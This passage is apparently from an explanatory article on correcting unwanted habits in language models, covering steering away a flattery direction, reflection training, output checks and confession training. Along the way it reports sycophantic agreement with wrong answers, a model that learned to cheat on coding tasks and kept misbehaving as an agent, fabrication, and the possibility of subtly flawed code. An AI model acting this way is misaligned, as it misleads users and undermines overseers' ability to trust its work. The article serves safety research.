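| Editing other activations | Removing a direction for flattery reduced it in Qwen3 8B | The edit may work if researchers have examples of the habit |
| Retraining the weights | Training on reflections reduced dishonesty in Haiku 4.5 | Training can change the habit, but may do so only in some situations |
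| Checking outputs | Comparing replies with known answers revealed flattery and needless disagreement | A check can catch the habit if its results are recognisable |

Steering doesn't have to go through the J-space. *Inoculate or reflect* subtracted a direction for flattery from the model that flattered most, and the model's agreement with wrong answers fell from 77% to 56%. The paper did not test whether this flattery used the J-space.

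Retraining can act on any route because it changes the weights, but it may not correct a behaviour completely. For example, the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks still misbehaved as a coding agent after safety training. Nobody has established whether that misbehaviour used the workspace.

The effects of reflection training are harder to predict. On the fabrication test, most of the improvement depended on concepts that training had put into the J-space. A habit that doesn't depend on those concepts might continue unchanged, even if the model can explain very well why the habit is wrong. But the training could also change the habit directly, since it updates weights that many processes share.

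Outputs can be easy to check when there is a known right answer, as with greatest common divisors, but many harmful results are harder to recognise.

The model itself might help reveal its behaviour, whereas reflection training aims to change it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to give a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. Training rewards the main answer for many qualities, including correctness and helpfulness, but rewards the confession only for honesty. The model receives no penalty for what it admits.

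A confession might expose even an automatic habit, because the model can reread what it has written. A question can also bring missing information into the J-space, as it did with the number of characters in a line. This is untested for harmful habits. A model that inserts a subtle flaw into code out of habit might not recognise the flaw when it rereads the code, so its confession could be honest but wrong.
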